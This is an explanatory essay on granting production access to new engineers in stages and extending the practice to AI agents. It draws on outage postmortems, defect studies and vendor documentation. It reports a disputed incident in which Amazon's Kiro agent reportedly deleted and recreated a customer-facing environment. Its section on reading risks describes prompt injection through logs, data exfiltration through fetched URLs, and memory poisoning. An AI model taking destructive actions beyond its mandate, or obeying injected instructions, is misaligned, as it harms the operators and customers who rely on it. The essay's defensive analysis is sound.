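# How engineering organizations grant production access to new staff, and what carries over to AI agents

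## Production access and why newcomers receive it in steps

In software engineering, production means the live systems and data that customers depend on, as opposed to the test and staging copies where engineers try things out. Production access is permission to read or change those systems, directly or through a tool. Engineering organizations usually start a new engineer with a small part of this access, often read-only, and add more as the engineer learns the system. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, now do some of the same work and need some of the same access. The organizations that run them therefore have to decide, as they long have for people, how much a new operator should be able to change and who should watch.

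Most changes reach production as new code. An engineer edits a copy of the program and submits the change for review as a pull request. Once a colleague approves it, the engineer merges it into the shared code, and an automated system deploys it by installing the new version on the live machines. Large companies check changes in several ways along the way. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day. Each one goes through automated tests, review and a canary deployment, in which a small share of machines runs the new version before the rest do. A small fraction still cause serious incidents.

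An engineer can also change the configuration, which means changing settings rather than the program itself, such as the maximum number of connections to a database or the list of servers that receive traffic. The most direct way to change a production system is to run a command. The engineer logs in to a live machine or opens an administrative tool and types an instruction. If the instruction contains a typing error, the system may carry it out as typed unless someone has built in a safeguard.

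Roles and credentials control who can do any of this. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can hold, such as "database reader". A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request. The system checks the credential, looks up the roles that go with it, and allows or refuses the request. This keeps out unauthorized people, but it doesn't protect against an authorized person who has logged in to the wrong machine.

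### Two accidents in 2017

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from the production database by mistake. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the service ran on one primary database server and one secondary, a standby that continuously copied the primary's changes. Heavy load that evening, partly from spam, made the secondary fall so far behind that the copying stopped. Engineers had to repair it by hand, by deleting the secondary's data and running a program that copies everything across again. The program hung without a useful message. It normally waits silently until the primary starts sending, but the colleague who knew this was not around and the company's written procedures did not make it clear. At about 23:30 UTC, the engineer guessed that leftover files were in the way and deleted the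 data directory again, but on the primary instead of the secondary. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

The daily backups had also been failing because the backup program did not match the database's version, and a mail server had rejected the messages that would have warned staff. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier for unrelated testing. The site was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

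Four weeks later, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the team behind the storage service S3 was investigating a slow billing system in Northern Virginia. At 9:37 a.m., an authorized team member following an established playbook ran a command to remove a few servers. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended. Those servers supported the index that holds the location of every stored object in the region and the system that allocates space for new objects. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 returned to normal at 1:54 p.m. The outage also disrupted other AWS services that relied on S3, and for two hours AWS could not update its status page because the page's administration console depended on S3.

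Neither company said how long the person had been in the job, and neither blamed the accident on inexperience. Both people had legitimate access and were doing ordinary repair work, and the one at AWS was following the written procedure.

AWS changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse to take any subsystem below its minimum capacity. GitLab focused instead on faster recovery and on making it obvious which machine an engineer is using, "instead of preventing production engineers from running certain commands". It argued that a safer delete command guards against one mistake but leaves many other ways to lose data. That is true, and GitLab's own missing backups are good evidence for putting recovery first. But a clearer label still relies on someone reading it late in a long incident, whereas the AWS limit works even when nobody is paying attention.

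### Does inexperience matter?

People with full access and a playbook can do this, which raises the question of whether being new adds any risk. Researchers have mostly studied that question through code, because version-control systems record who changed which line and when.

*Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, by Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, examines commits (recorded changes to the code) in the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the Xorg display server. The researchers searched for commits with the word "fix" in the description, traced the repaired lines back to the commit that had last touched them, and counted that earlier commit as buggy. In Linux, about 30% of commits from developers with less than two years on the project were buggy, against about 21% from developers with more. The method is rough, because only 75% to 87% of the supposed fixes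 in a hand-checked sample were real, depending on the project. When the researchers measured experience by lines written instead of time since a first contribution, they found no clear link between experience and bugginess in Linux or Xorg.

Other work suggests the opposite. In *An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits*, Tufano, Bavota and colleagues (2015) measured how well each developer knew the files in a change, across five Java projects. They were surprised to find that the commits that later needed fixing came from the more experienced developers. Those developers also made the more complex changes, which probably explains the result. Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, found that experience with the file in question matters more than general experience. That fits the GitLab case rather well, since the engineers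 there lacked one fact about one program.

Studies of staff turnover also give mixed results. Audris Mockus studied a large industrial software project and found that recent departures were associated with more customer-reported defects, but the arrival of newcomers was not. Aranda (2011) suggests in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* that newcomers may not be linked to defects because they get simple tasks at the start. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) point out in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* that the company, Avaya, was outsourcing work and laying people off at the time, which may partly explain the finding about departures. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues found in *Don't Touch My Code!* that the number of low-expertise developers working on a part of Microsoft's Windows Vista or Windows 7 was related to that part's faults before release and its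 failures afterwards.

*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues) studied five open-source projects and reported that newcomers hurt quality. It compared how much code newcomers had added or deleted in each part of a project over six months with the number of bug fixes that part later needed, relative to its size. The two clearly rose together in three of the five projects. However, activity by developers who had stayed from the previous six months showed the same pattern in four, and the study had no information on who wrote the bugs. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with four other programs for extracting a project's history, and the original conclusion held with only one of them.

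Schulte, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note in *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023) that studies like these observe projects without intervening in them. If a project uses both automated tests and code review, and both correlate with fewer bugs, the data cannot show which one reduced them. Similarly, organizations give newcomers easy tasks and check the results closely, so a finding that newcomers cause no extra faults could mean that they are safe or that the precautions work. People who contributed to Linux exactly once had a lower share of buggy commits than weekly or monthly contributors. Eyolfson and colleagues presume that the one-time contributors' patches were simple or closely reviewed, which would fit the second explanation.

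The research gives only modest support to the idea that new engineers are more dangerous in general, and somewhat better support to the idea that people are more dangerous in systems they do not know. The second idea is an argument for widening access system by system rather than by years of service. The research covers faults in code, most of which a reviewer had some chance to see, but not mistyped commands, the kind of error that brought down S3.

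Companies that try to predict risky changes disagree about how much the author matters. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes Meta's model, which combines about a dozen predictors chosen from a pool of almost 100. The pool covers the author's expertise as well as properties of the change and its files. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup (2026) used only features of the change itself and still caught 83% of the risky changes on average, in data from Amazon's Prime Video and a public collection of Apache projects. The structural complexity of the code was a much better signal than the number of lines. AI agents have no tenure in the ordinary sense, but an organization can judge what an agent proposes to do even if it has no good way of judging how experienced the agent is.

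### Least privilege and the five practices

The classic argument for limiting access does not depend on the results of these studies. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. On this view, a new engineer gets little access because the job requires little, and the access grows when the job does. Organizations don't need to judge the person's competence to apply the principle, though in practice they do.

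In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe how Google applies least privilege to people, automated tasks and individual machines. They ask engineers to imagine the worst mistake they could make with good intentions, and to count how many of their emergency commands could cause an outage with a single typo. Because controls take engineering time and slow people down, they recommend sorting access by the harm it could do, with light rules for reading public data and no permanent access to the most sensitive data. Tight rules can also backfire, because engineers who have no adequate place to test will get around the controls to test in production.

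Five practices put the principle to work or make up for its gaps:

- Staged permissions give a newcomer a few rights at first and more later, as when Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* suggests starting trainees with read-only access.
- Pairing puts the newcomer beside an experienced engineer, first to watch live work and then to do it under supervision.
- Change review means that someone other than the author examines a proposed change before it reaches production.
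- Break-glass access, which takes its name from fire alarms, is an emergency route around the normal limits whose use the organization records and examines afterwards.
- Separation of duties is the rule that no one person can complete a sensitive operation alone.

Software can also enforce limits on everyone, regardless of seniority. AWS's repaired tool does this, and so does a safe proxy, which runs only the commands its rules allow.

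### When the operator is an AI agent

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model receives a task and proposes an action, such as a command, a code change or a call to a cloud service. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. The loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

An agent needs a credential to act on production, and it can get one in several ways. The easiest is for an engineer to start the agent inside their own login session. The agent can then do whatever the engineer can do, and the system records its actions under the engineer's name. Another way is to store a token where the agent's program can read it. Any program with a copy can use the token until it expires or somebody cancels it. An administrator can also create a separate account for the agent, so that its actions can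 be distinguished from a person's, and give that account a role chosen for the task. Borrowing a login is usually the furthest of these from least privilege. A senior engineer who starts an agent that way for a ten-minute job gives a new operator access that no new colleague would get on the first day.

Agents differ from new engineers in speed, volume and accountability, and each of these needs an exact meaning.

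*Speed* is the number of actions an operator carries out per minute. Human supervision depends on the pauses between actions, when a colleague can object or the operator can have second thoughts. GitLab's engineer had second thoughts almost immediately after running a single command and still lost 300 GB. An agent that issues commands in quick succession can be several steps past a mistake before anyone has read the command that caused it.

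*Volume* is the total number of changes an operator produces per day across all copies running in parallel. It is separate from speed, because a hundred copies of an agent that works no faster than a person still produce a hundred times as much as that person. High volume strains whoever checks the work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) deals with review at a company where the number of changes is rising rapidly, and proposes automating part of the review process while keeping people accountable for it.

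*Accountability* means that others can question an identifiable person about an action, penalize them for it, or make them pay for the harm. Questioning may be the most useful of these. GitLab could explain its accident because the engineer could say which server they had thought they were on, and the remedies the company published were all repairs to systems and procedures. An agent can also answer questions, but its answer is newly generated text and may not match whatever produced the action. Nobody can fire or sue an agent, so any penalty has to fall on the person or company that started it, gave it access, or built it.

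## Staged permissions: reading first, changing later

Newcomers usually start with access to test systems, then get permission to read production, then to change it through the deployment pipeline, and then to change it directly. The last step is going on call, which means being responsible for responding to alarms from live systems. With each step, a single mistake can do more damage, or fewer people get a chance to catch it. Companies vary the order, and some deliberately skip the early steps.

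### The steps for people

A test system protects production only if the two are properly separate. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the test environment its own credentials, so that a badly written test can't overwrite live data or take down a live service. If one password works for both, a newcomer who thinks they are practising could change the real database by entering the wrong address.

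Test machines are also a good place to allow access that staff no longer have in production. *How Google Protects Its Production Services* (Google, 2024) explains that most Google staff have lost shell access to production, meaning the ability to log in to a machine and type any command. Development teams still have it on test machines. Shell access lasted as long as it did partly because it helps teach how the layers of a system fit together.

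Test copies rarely have real traffic or real customers' odd data, so a newcomer eventually has to look at the live system. Read-only access lets them see its load, settings and logs (programs' running records of what they do) without changing anything. Google suggests this as the first tier for trainee site reliability engineers, or SREs, the staff who keep its services running. A later tier lets them change production. On the Google Search team, trainees earn higher levels of access, called "powerups", by completing sections of a learning checklist, and they get the highest level as they approach on-call duty. This ties access to knowledge of a particular system, the basis best supported by the research on experience and defects.

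Read access carries risk, even when people hold it. In Barrett and colleagues' example scheme, reading sensitive data carries a medium to high risk, while writing to it carries only a medium one. A backup can often repair a mistaken change to a customer's record, but it can't undo a leak. A team that grants read-only access therefore still has to decide what the newcomer can read, which is easy for machine load and error rates but harder for customers' messages.

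At the pipeline step, the newcomer changes production only through pull requests. Google's recommended starter projects include making a trivial change that users can see and following it through release. Another is adding monitoring to a part of the service that has none, which forces the newcomer to compare how the system should behave with how it does. In both cases, the newcomer affects production without having permission to log in to it.

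Direct changes reach production without a buffer, and some large companies have tried to eliminate this level of access altogether. At Google, staff normally go through safe proxies, and only a few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still have shell access to production. Even they need someone else's approval, except when the usual ways in have failed and the company is locked out of its own systems. A very senior Google engineer may therefore have less freedom to run commands on a live machine than a new hire at a small start-up.

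Engineers who go on call may have the same permissions as the week before, but they now use them alone, often at night, while something is already broken. They may need to restart a service, redirect traffic or undo a release within minutes, and there may be nobody awake to ask.

### Holding access only while it is needed

An engineer who has completed all these steps could keep the permissions through nights, holidays and months of unrelated work. This is called standing access. It is convenient in an emergency, but it also lets a thief use a stolen credential at any hour, and a command typed into the wrong window will probably run.

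In Google's production environment, members of a role can read, write and delete the data the role owns, and run programs with its authority. To avoid giving engineers on the team this access by default, Google uses a system called access on demand, which makes them eligible members instead. Google says eligibility only lets them request access.

To repair a damaged record that belongs to such a role, an engineer requests temporary membership and gives a business justification. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification has to refer to an ongoing production emergency. Another authorized person then approves or refuses the request. If they approve it, the engineer joins the role, and the membership expires automatically, typically in less than a day. The system records the grant and what the engineer did with it.

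If access expires after each job, an engineer who needs a role for two four-hour jobs in a 30-day month would hold it for 8 hours instead of 720. Someone who stole the engineer's login at a random moment would have about a 1% chance of finding the role active. The thief could still request access, but would have to persuade a colleague that the reason was real. Expiry also removes old permissions that people forget to revoke when someone changes teams.

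Temporary access does much less to protect against mistakes made during the job. In the 2017 accidents, the engineers at GitLab and AWS would presumably both have had an active grant when they ran the wrong command. Temporary access limits when someone can do damage, but a separate control has to limit how much. Partly for this reason, Google treats temporary access as a fallback. Its safe proxies handle most routine jobs, so engineers seldom need the full role.

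Eligibility for a role can be one of the stages. A team can leave a new engineer off the eligible list for its most powerful role, add them once they know the system, and still have a second person review each request. The engineer then doesn't go straight from having no powerful access to having it permanently.

### Shipping code on the first day

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, became known for doing almost the opposite. Schauenberg states the policy in *Development, Deployment and Collaboration at Etsy*: "If this is your first day at Etsy, you deploy the site." Any employee, including those who did not write code for a living, could also sign up for an "engineering rotation" and, with an engineer's help, deploy the code that added their photo to the company's about page. Etsy reported that 70 employees had done this in a year, some in their second week.

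The company could do this because it had made deployment routine. According to *Building Software at Etsy* (2016), about 200 programmers updated the site more than 40 times a day, and colleagues reviewed nearly every line. Programmers who wanted to deploy queued in a chat channel and deployed in groups. The first person in the group pressed a button that sent the group's code to a staging server called Princess, which had the same code and data as the real site. Once everyone in the group had checked their own changes there and the automated tests had passed, the same person pressed another button to send the code to production.

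Etsy's *Quantum of Deployment* describes how the company's deployment tool changed its releases. Before the tool, a release needed three developers and an operations engineer, with everyone else on standby, and took more than an hour. With it, one person could release in less than two minutes. Fast releases also allow fast repairs, because a corrected or earlier version can go out the same way. Etsy also used config flags, settings that switch a feature on or off without a new release. The later *Introducing a product delivery culture at Etsy* reports that the company was deploying hundreds of times a day, with about 30 minutes between an engineer recording a change and customers receiving it.

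Facebook put all its new engineers through a six-week "bootcamp", whatever their rank. In *Hiring and Bootcamp at Facebook*, Goldfein (2024) recalls joining as a former vice president at the software company VMware who had not written code in seven years, and receiving a desk, a laptop, an account and five bugs to fix. Many newcomers sent code to the live site within their first week, according to Facebook (2009), but mentors reviewed everything they wrote. According to DZone, Facebook's release engineers judged each change partly by its size, how much discussion it had caused in review, and the author's "push karma", meaning how many problems that person's code had caused before.

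Hodgson (2019) argues that first-day deployment mainly benefits the team. To promise it safely, a team has to build good enough tests and quick releases, and everyone else's changes then go through the same system. Hodgson concedes that a change to critical business logic would be rather ambitious for a first day. At Watershed, which makes carbon-accounting software, one new engineer's first change corrected a date format. Watershed gives each engineer a separate set of realistic test data, which they can reset at any time, so newcomers can experiment without touching customers' data.

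These are mostly companies' own accounts of a practice they were proud of, so they are better evidence that first-day deployment can work than of how often it goes wrong. Still, the practice skips fewer stages of access than it seems to. Newcomers start at the pipeline stage, where checks are in place, with a change so small that a failure would hardly matter, and they don't get permission to run commands on the database.

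The practice also depends on changes being reversible. If a photo appears in the wrong place, somebody can restore the old page in minutes, but restoring old code does not bring back customer orders that the new code deleted. A company can therefore sensibly let people deploy on their first day but make them wait months for permission to delete data.

### The steps for agents

Several organizations have drawn up similar ladders for AI agents. The lowest rung in tianpan.co's *Let the Agent Answer the Page First* (2026) is the "Narrator". When an alarm fires, the agent reads the monitoring data, recent deployments and written procedures, then posts a summary with its leading explanation. People carry out every action. Each claim in the summary needs a link that an engineer can check in under thirty seconds.

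Google has a more formal scale, which Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, set out:

- At level 0, people do everything.
- At level 1, software monitors and investigates, and a person approves and carries out any change.
- At level 2, the agent can carry out a change once a person has approved it.
- At level 3, the agent acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations.
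- At level 4, the agent handles the whole incident, including trying another remedy if one fails.

Even level 1 seems useful. In Google's controlled comparisons, giving on-call engineers only a likely cause and some steps for checking it cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first to production alerts, works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents.

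An agent's level can also drop quickly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a separate control program that checks each action the agent proposes. If production looks unusual or the risk is high, the program reduces a level 3 request to level 2 and asks a person to approve it. Such a temporary reduction is easy with an agent and causes no offense, whereas few managers would take away an engineer's permissions for one busy afternoon.

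#### A read-only agent at Amazon

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an agent to investigate alarms. When an alarm opens a ticket, a dispatcher program starts a new session of Kiro's command-line tool for that ticket. The session has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts and is also connected to logs, tickets, deployment pipelines, code review and Slack. The agent starts with an index of 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation, and opens the full text of the one that matches.

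The strongest available model leads the investigation, and cheaper models run searches in parallel. When the evidence is ambiguous, the system asks models from three companies and looks for more evidence if they disagree.

At 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, an alarm indicated that answers from one AI model were stalling halfway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity, recommended a next step, and linked each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

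A week earlier, a similar alarm had seemed to show that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched every error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the service's isolated groups of servers. Further checks revealed a hidden bug in another system the service relied on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

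Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and Somarouthu says the rest can be gated, or made to wait for permission. The figure helps explain why investigation is a sensible first job for an agent, but it doesn't measure safety, because it counts calls regardless of their consequences. An agent that made 999 harmless queries and then deleted a database would score 99.9%. In an investigation with 200 tool calls, the remaining 3.1% would still come to about six writes, some of which must be ordinary ones such as posting the diagnosis on the ticket. The read-only accounts prevent the agent from changing the servers, whatever the percentage is.

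Other companies already let agents work at the pipeline step. AWS has published a design in which an agent investigates an incident, writes a fix on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which a person must approve before the pipeline deploys it. At the software company LaunchDarkly, three agents with narrow jobs pass work to one another through the ticket system and can take an alert to an open pull request without routine human help. The agents' work is close to what a new Etsy engineer did on the first day, except that the agents fix real faults.

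#### Permission levels in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells an operations agent for its Azure cloud, called Azure SRE Agent. Each agent has its own identity, separate from its users' identities. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the customer chooses between two permission levels when creating an agent. "Reader" lets the agent view the chosen groups of cloud resources, and "Privileged" adds roles that let it change them. If the customer chooses no groups, the agent starts with no permissions. The customer can later remove the agent's access to a whole group but can't remove a single permission, so access can only be reduced in rather large steps.

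An agent with Reader permissions can still make some changes, because every agent also gets a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings. Microsoft advises granting this role across the customer's whole subscription, the account that contains the groups. If an agent wrongly closes a real alert, people may not notice that a server is failing, even though the agent changed nothing on the server itself.

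A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent must ask before acting. In Review mode it proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* calls this "graduated trust" and adds a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends starting in Review mode, watching for two to four weeks, and then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that staff consistently approve.

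Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but each new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode unless someone changes it. New scheduled tasks also start in Autonomous mode by default, although the agent as a whole starts in Review mode.

If the agent lacks a permission it needs, it can ask to borrow an administrator's for a single operation. It then returns to its own identity and, Microsoft says, does not keep the borrowed rights. Ordinary users can request actions but can't approve them, according to Microsoft's *User roles*. This resembles access on demand, where a person approves a temporary increase in access for a particular purpose. A Reader agent with this feature can therefore be quite useful while holding few permissions between jobs.

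### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025 an agent with much wider permissions was involved in an outage at AWS. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed the agent, Kiro, to make some changes to a system that customers use. Kiro concluded it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described an outage involving a different Amazon coding tool, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

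Amazon disputed this account the next day. It said the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had asked about it. Amazon called the report of another AWS outage "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

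Amazon has a good argument. If the role had not included permission to delete the environment, the system would have blocked the command, whether it came from Kiro or an engineer. AWS's 2017 storage outage, which involved no AI, did far more damage than this incident.

Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action. That is roughly true of commands. According to Kiro, version 1.0 with no extra rules can read the files in a project and run read-only commands in the version-control program git, and has to ask about everything else. But Kiro's *Privacy and security* describes a default mode called Autopilot, in which the tool carries out several steps without approval, although it still asks before running an unrecognized command. Neither source shows which settings the engineer used in December. A permission prompt would not have narrowed the role anyway,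 because the agent would have had the same power to delete if the engineer had clicked "approve".

One argument against Amazon's reading is that people and agents use spare permissions differently. A person may hold an overly broad role for months without trouble, because it wouldn't occur to them to delete a working environment to fix a small problem. An agent trying to finish a task may use whatever works, so the same configuration mistake could be more dangerous with an agent. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and one disputed incident can't settle the question.

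Whoever is right about that, the more important problem is that Kiro did not gain its access in stages. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated the AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, without requiring a second person's approval. Setting up the role as AWS intended would have limited the damage, but Kiro would still have started with all the access that the engineer had presumably earned over time.

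Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google say that agents must not work with their developers' standing credentials, because one bad prompt could bring down servers worldwide. Agents need their own identities and should receive access on demand. This extends the argument Barrett and colleagues made against giving tools implicit authority, years before tools could choose their own commands.

After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access. That would help on either reading of the event, but The Stack notes that the company didn't explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. A colleague who approves an engineer's request is judging whether that engineer should have access for that job. If the engineer then hands the session to an agent, nobody has reviewed what the agent will do with it.

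### Why reading is riskier for an agent

A new engineer who found the sentence "send the database password to this address" in a log would probably report it, but a language model may follow it. The model receives its task, its rules and the log's contents as one long piece of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from data. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection.

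*AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit an agent that investigates incidents. The attacker gets an application to write a malicious instruction to its log, sometimes just by typing it into a website form, if the application records what users type. When something later breaks, the agent reads the log and follows the instruction, using its own access to leak passwords or customer data. The attacker doesn't need an account on the company's systems.

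This is a serious objection to tianpan.co's claim that a wrong narrative is the only risk when an agent can't touch production. Even the wrong narrative could be deliberate, because someone who can write to the log can try to steer the diagnosis so that the on-call engineer carries out the harmful step by hand.

To leak data, an agent needs access to private information, exposure to text that an outsider can influence, and a way to send information out. An incident agent nearly always has the first two, since its job is to read private data and untrusted text. The third can be easy to overlook. Azure SRE Agent's Review mode shows approval buttons only for changes to cloud infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, and Microsoft tells customers to add separate controls if they want those actions checked. Kiro's Supervised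 mode similarly reviews changes to files but does not limit which files the agent reads or its network access, according to Kiro's *Privacy and security*.

Looking up a web page can send data out. An attacker might instruct the agent to fetch a page whose address includes a secret key, and the attacker's server would then record the key. Most permission systems would class that request as a read. Somarouthu describes reads as safe and reversible, which is true of their effect on the servers, but the disclosure of a key can't be reversed.

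Memory creates a further problem for agents. The Kiro team's agent stores lessons from past work for later sessions. Somarouthu reports that the system once accidentally saved raw ticket comments, which the agent then treated as operational wisdom in later sessions. Anyone able to comment on a ticket could have used the same route to plant an instruction that persisted across sessions.

In 2025, someone planted a malicious prompt in a related Amazon product, the Amazon Q extension for a popular code editor. AWS traced it to an access token whose permissions were too broad, according to TechTarget.

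Read-only access is still a sensible place for an agent to start, but it needs a narrower definition than for a person. The team has to keep passwords and customers' private data out of what the agent can read, and restrict where it can send anything. An incident agent could, for example, read the logs and write only to one internal ticket. A separate session without access to production could do any web searches the agent needs. New employees often get email, web access and a view of production in the same week, but an agent should not have that combination.

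## Deciding when a newcomer is ready for more access

A team that grants access in stages has to decide when someone moves up. It can look at the person's record or set tests. Ordinary work produces the record with no extra effort, but six months without an accident may only mean that nothing difficult came up. Google's site reliability teams use several kinds of test to find out how a trainee would handle a difficult situation.

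### Checklists, rehearsals and broken systems

The on-call learning checklist used by Google's Search team has a section for each part of the system. The example that Google gives covers a server nicknamed the Mixer, which combines search results. In brief, it lists:

- **Neighboring systems:** the server that sends requests to the Mixer, and the three systems that the Mixer calls in turn.
- **People to ask:** three expert engineers, plus contacts among the developers.
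- **Things to know before moving on:** which groups of machines run the Mixer, how to roll back a release, and which of the systems behind it are critical and why.
- **Documents to read:** parts of an overview, a performance analysis and the playbook for rolling out a new server.
- **Comprehension questions:** for example, how a company holiday changes the release schedule, or how to fix a bad update to the location data.

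The checklist contains no step-by-step procedures. Trainees work out the answers from the documents and the experts, and a mentor checks their answers. Someone who has released the Mixer twenty times without trouble may never have had to roll it back, so a comprehension question can show whether they know how when their record can't. At GitLab, a question about what the copying program prints while it waits might have exposed the knowledge gap that led to the 2017 deletion.

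Newcomers to the Search team also rewrite one or two of the most outdated sections, and senior engineers review the changes. Mistakes in the rewrite show reviewers what a newcomer has misunderstood before the misunderstanding can affect a live machine.

Teams can test a newcomer's judgment by rehearsing disasters. Many Google teams regularly run a session called the "Wheel of Misfortune". A game master picks two people to play the on-call engineers, announces an alarm, and asks what they would do. The players name a graph they would look at or a command they would run, and the game master describes the result. The game master also plays any other team they call. After 30 to 60 minutes, the group has seen what the players check first, which assumptions they cling to, and whether they ask for help. *Training Site Reliability Engineers* (Petoff, van Winkel and colleagues, 2019) points out that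 an overwhelmed engineer can eventually freeze, and recommends teaching people to notice the symptoms and hand the incident over in time. Months of quiet work don't show whether an engineer can do that.

Google also has trainees repair deliberately broken systems, because talking through a disaster doesn't require them to use the real tools. The team diverts one copy of a service from live traffic, or borrows a staging copy, and sends it artificial requests. A senior engineer then introduces a fault, such as a wrong setting or a memory leak, for the trainee to find and fix. The Search team's quarterly version is called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Participants predict how the system will react before anyone damages it. A wrong prediction reveals a gap in someone's understanding, even if they would have stumbled on the right repair.

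Some teams give trainees a final exam before they go on call, to test whether they can combine what they have learned. Others accept the completed checklist as enough.

Google recommends these practices from experience and gives no figures on whether trainees who do well in them later cause fewer outages. The practices still make sense because they put people in situations that ordinary work seldom produces.

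### What a clean record proves

Suppose an engineer has made *n* changes and none has failed. Suppose too that every change has the same chance *p* of failing, and that the result of one doesn't affect another. The chance that a single change succeeds is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate so high that the clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

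(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3. Dividing by *n* gives the rule of three, that *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean changes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record is too short to rule out 1%.

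An engineer who makes five changes a week with a 1% failure rate causes one failure every 20 weeks, which many teams could tolerate. A group of agents that makes 1,000 changes a day at the same rate causes ten failures a day. The engineer needs 60 weeks to make 300 changes, while the agents need about seven hours.

The agents' volume gives them no advantage here, so a company can't shorten the probation by running more copies in production. If an operator makes *r* changes a day and goes *T* days without a failure, then *n* = *rT*. The bound on failures per day is *r* × 3/(*rT*) = 3/*T*, which doesn't depend on the number of changes. To show that they cause no more than one failure in 20 weeks, the agents would need 60 clean weeks, just like the engineer. At 1,000 changes a day, that is 420,000 changes.

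Under the rule, a misspelled label and a deleted database also count as one failure each. A team that wants to distinguish them needs to count serious failures separately, and at first that count will be zero for almost everyone.

### Why the calculation flatters agents

#### Copies share their faults

The rule of three assumes that the tries are independent. A hundred copies of one agent share a model, so their tries are less independent than those of a hundred engineers, whose habits and blind spots differ somewhat. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ran seven models five times each on 100 difficult programming tasks in existing codebases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average of any model in the study, but it scored zero on all five runs of a task about how canceling a job should interact with its result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came sixth overall,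 averaged 75.6% on that task.

Suppose an agent's 300 clean changes consisted of ten kinds of job, each done 30 times, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given kind. The record then contains only ten independent tries. Solving the equation with *n* = 10 gives an upper bound of about 26%, so the agent could still fail at about a quarter of all kinds of job.

#### One success may not repeat

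Agents can also give different results on the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as succeeding on every repeated run rather than on average. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run has only a 59% chance of succeeding on five in a row.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 of the 100 tasks at least once in five runs, but only nine on all five. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 on every run. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Opus. For a change to production, where the first attempt may be the one that counts, the number of tasks solved on every run matters more. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose these tasks because current models found them hard, so models should do considerably better on routine work.

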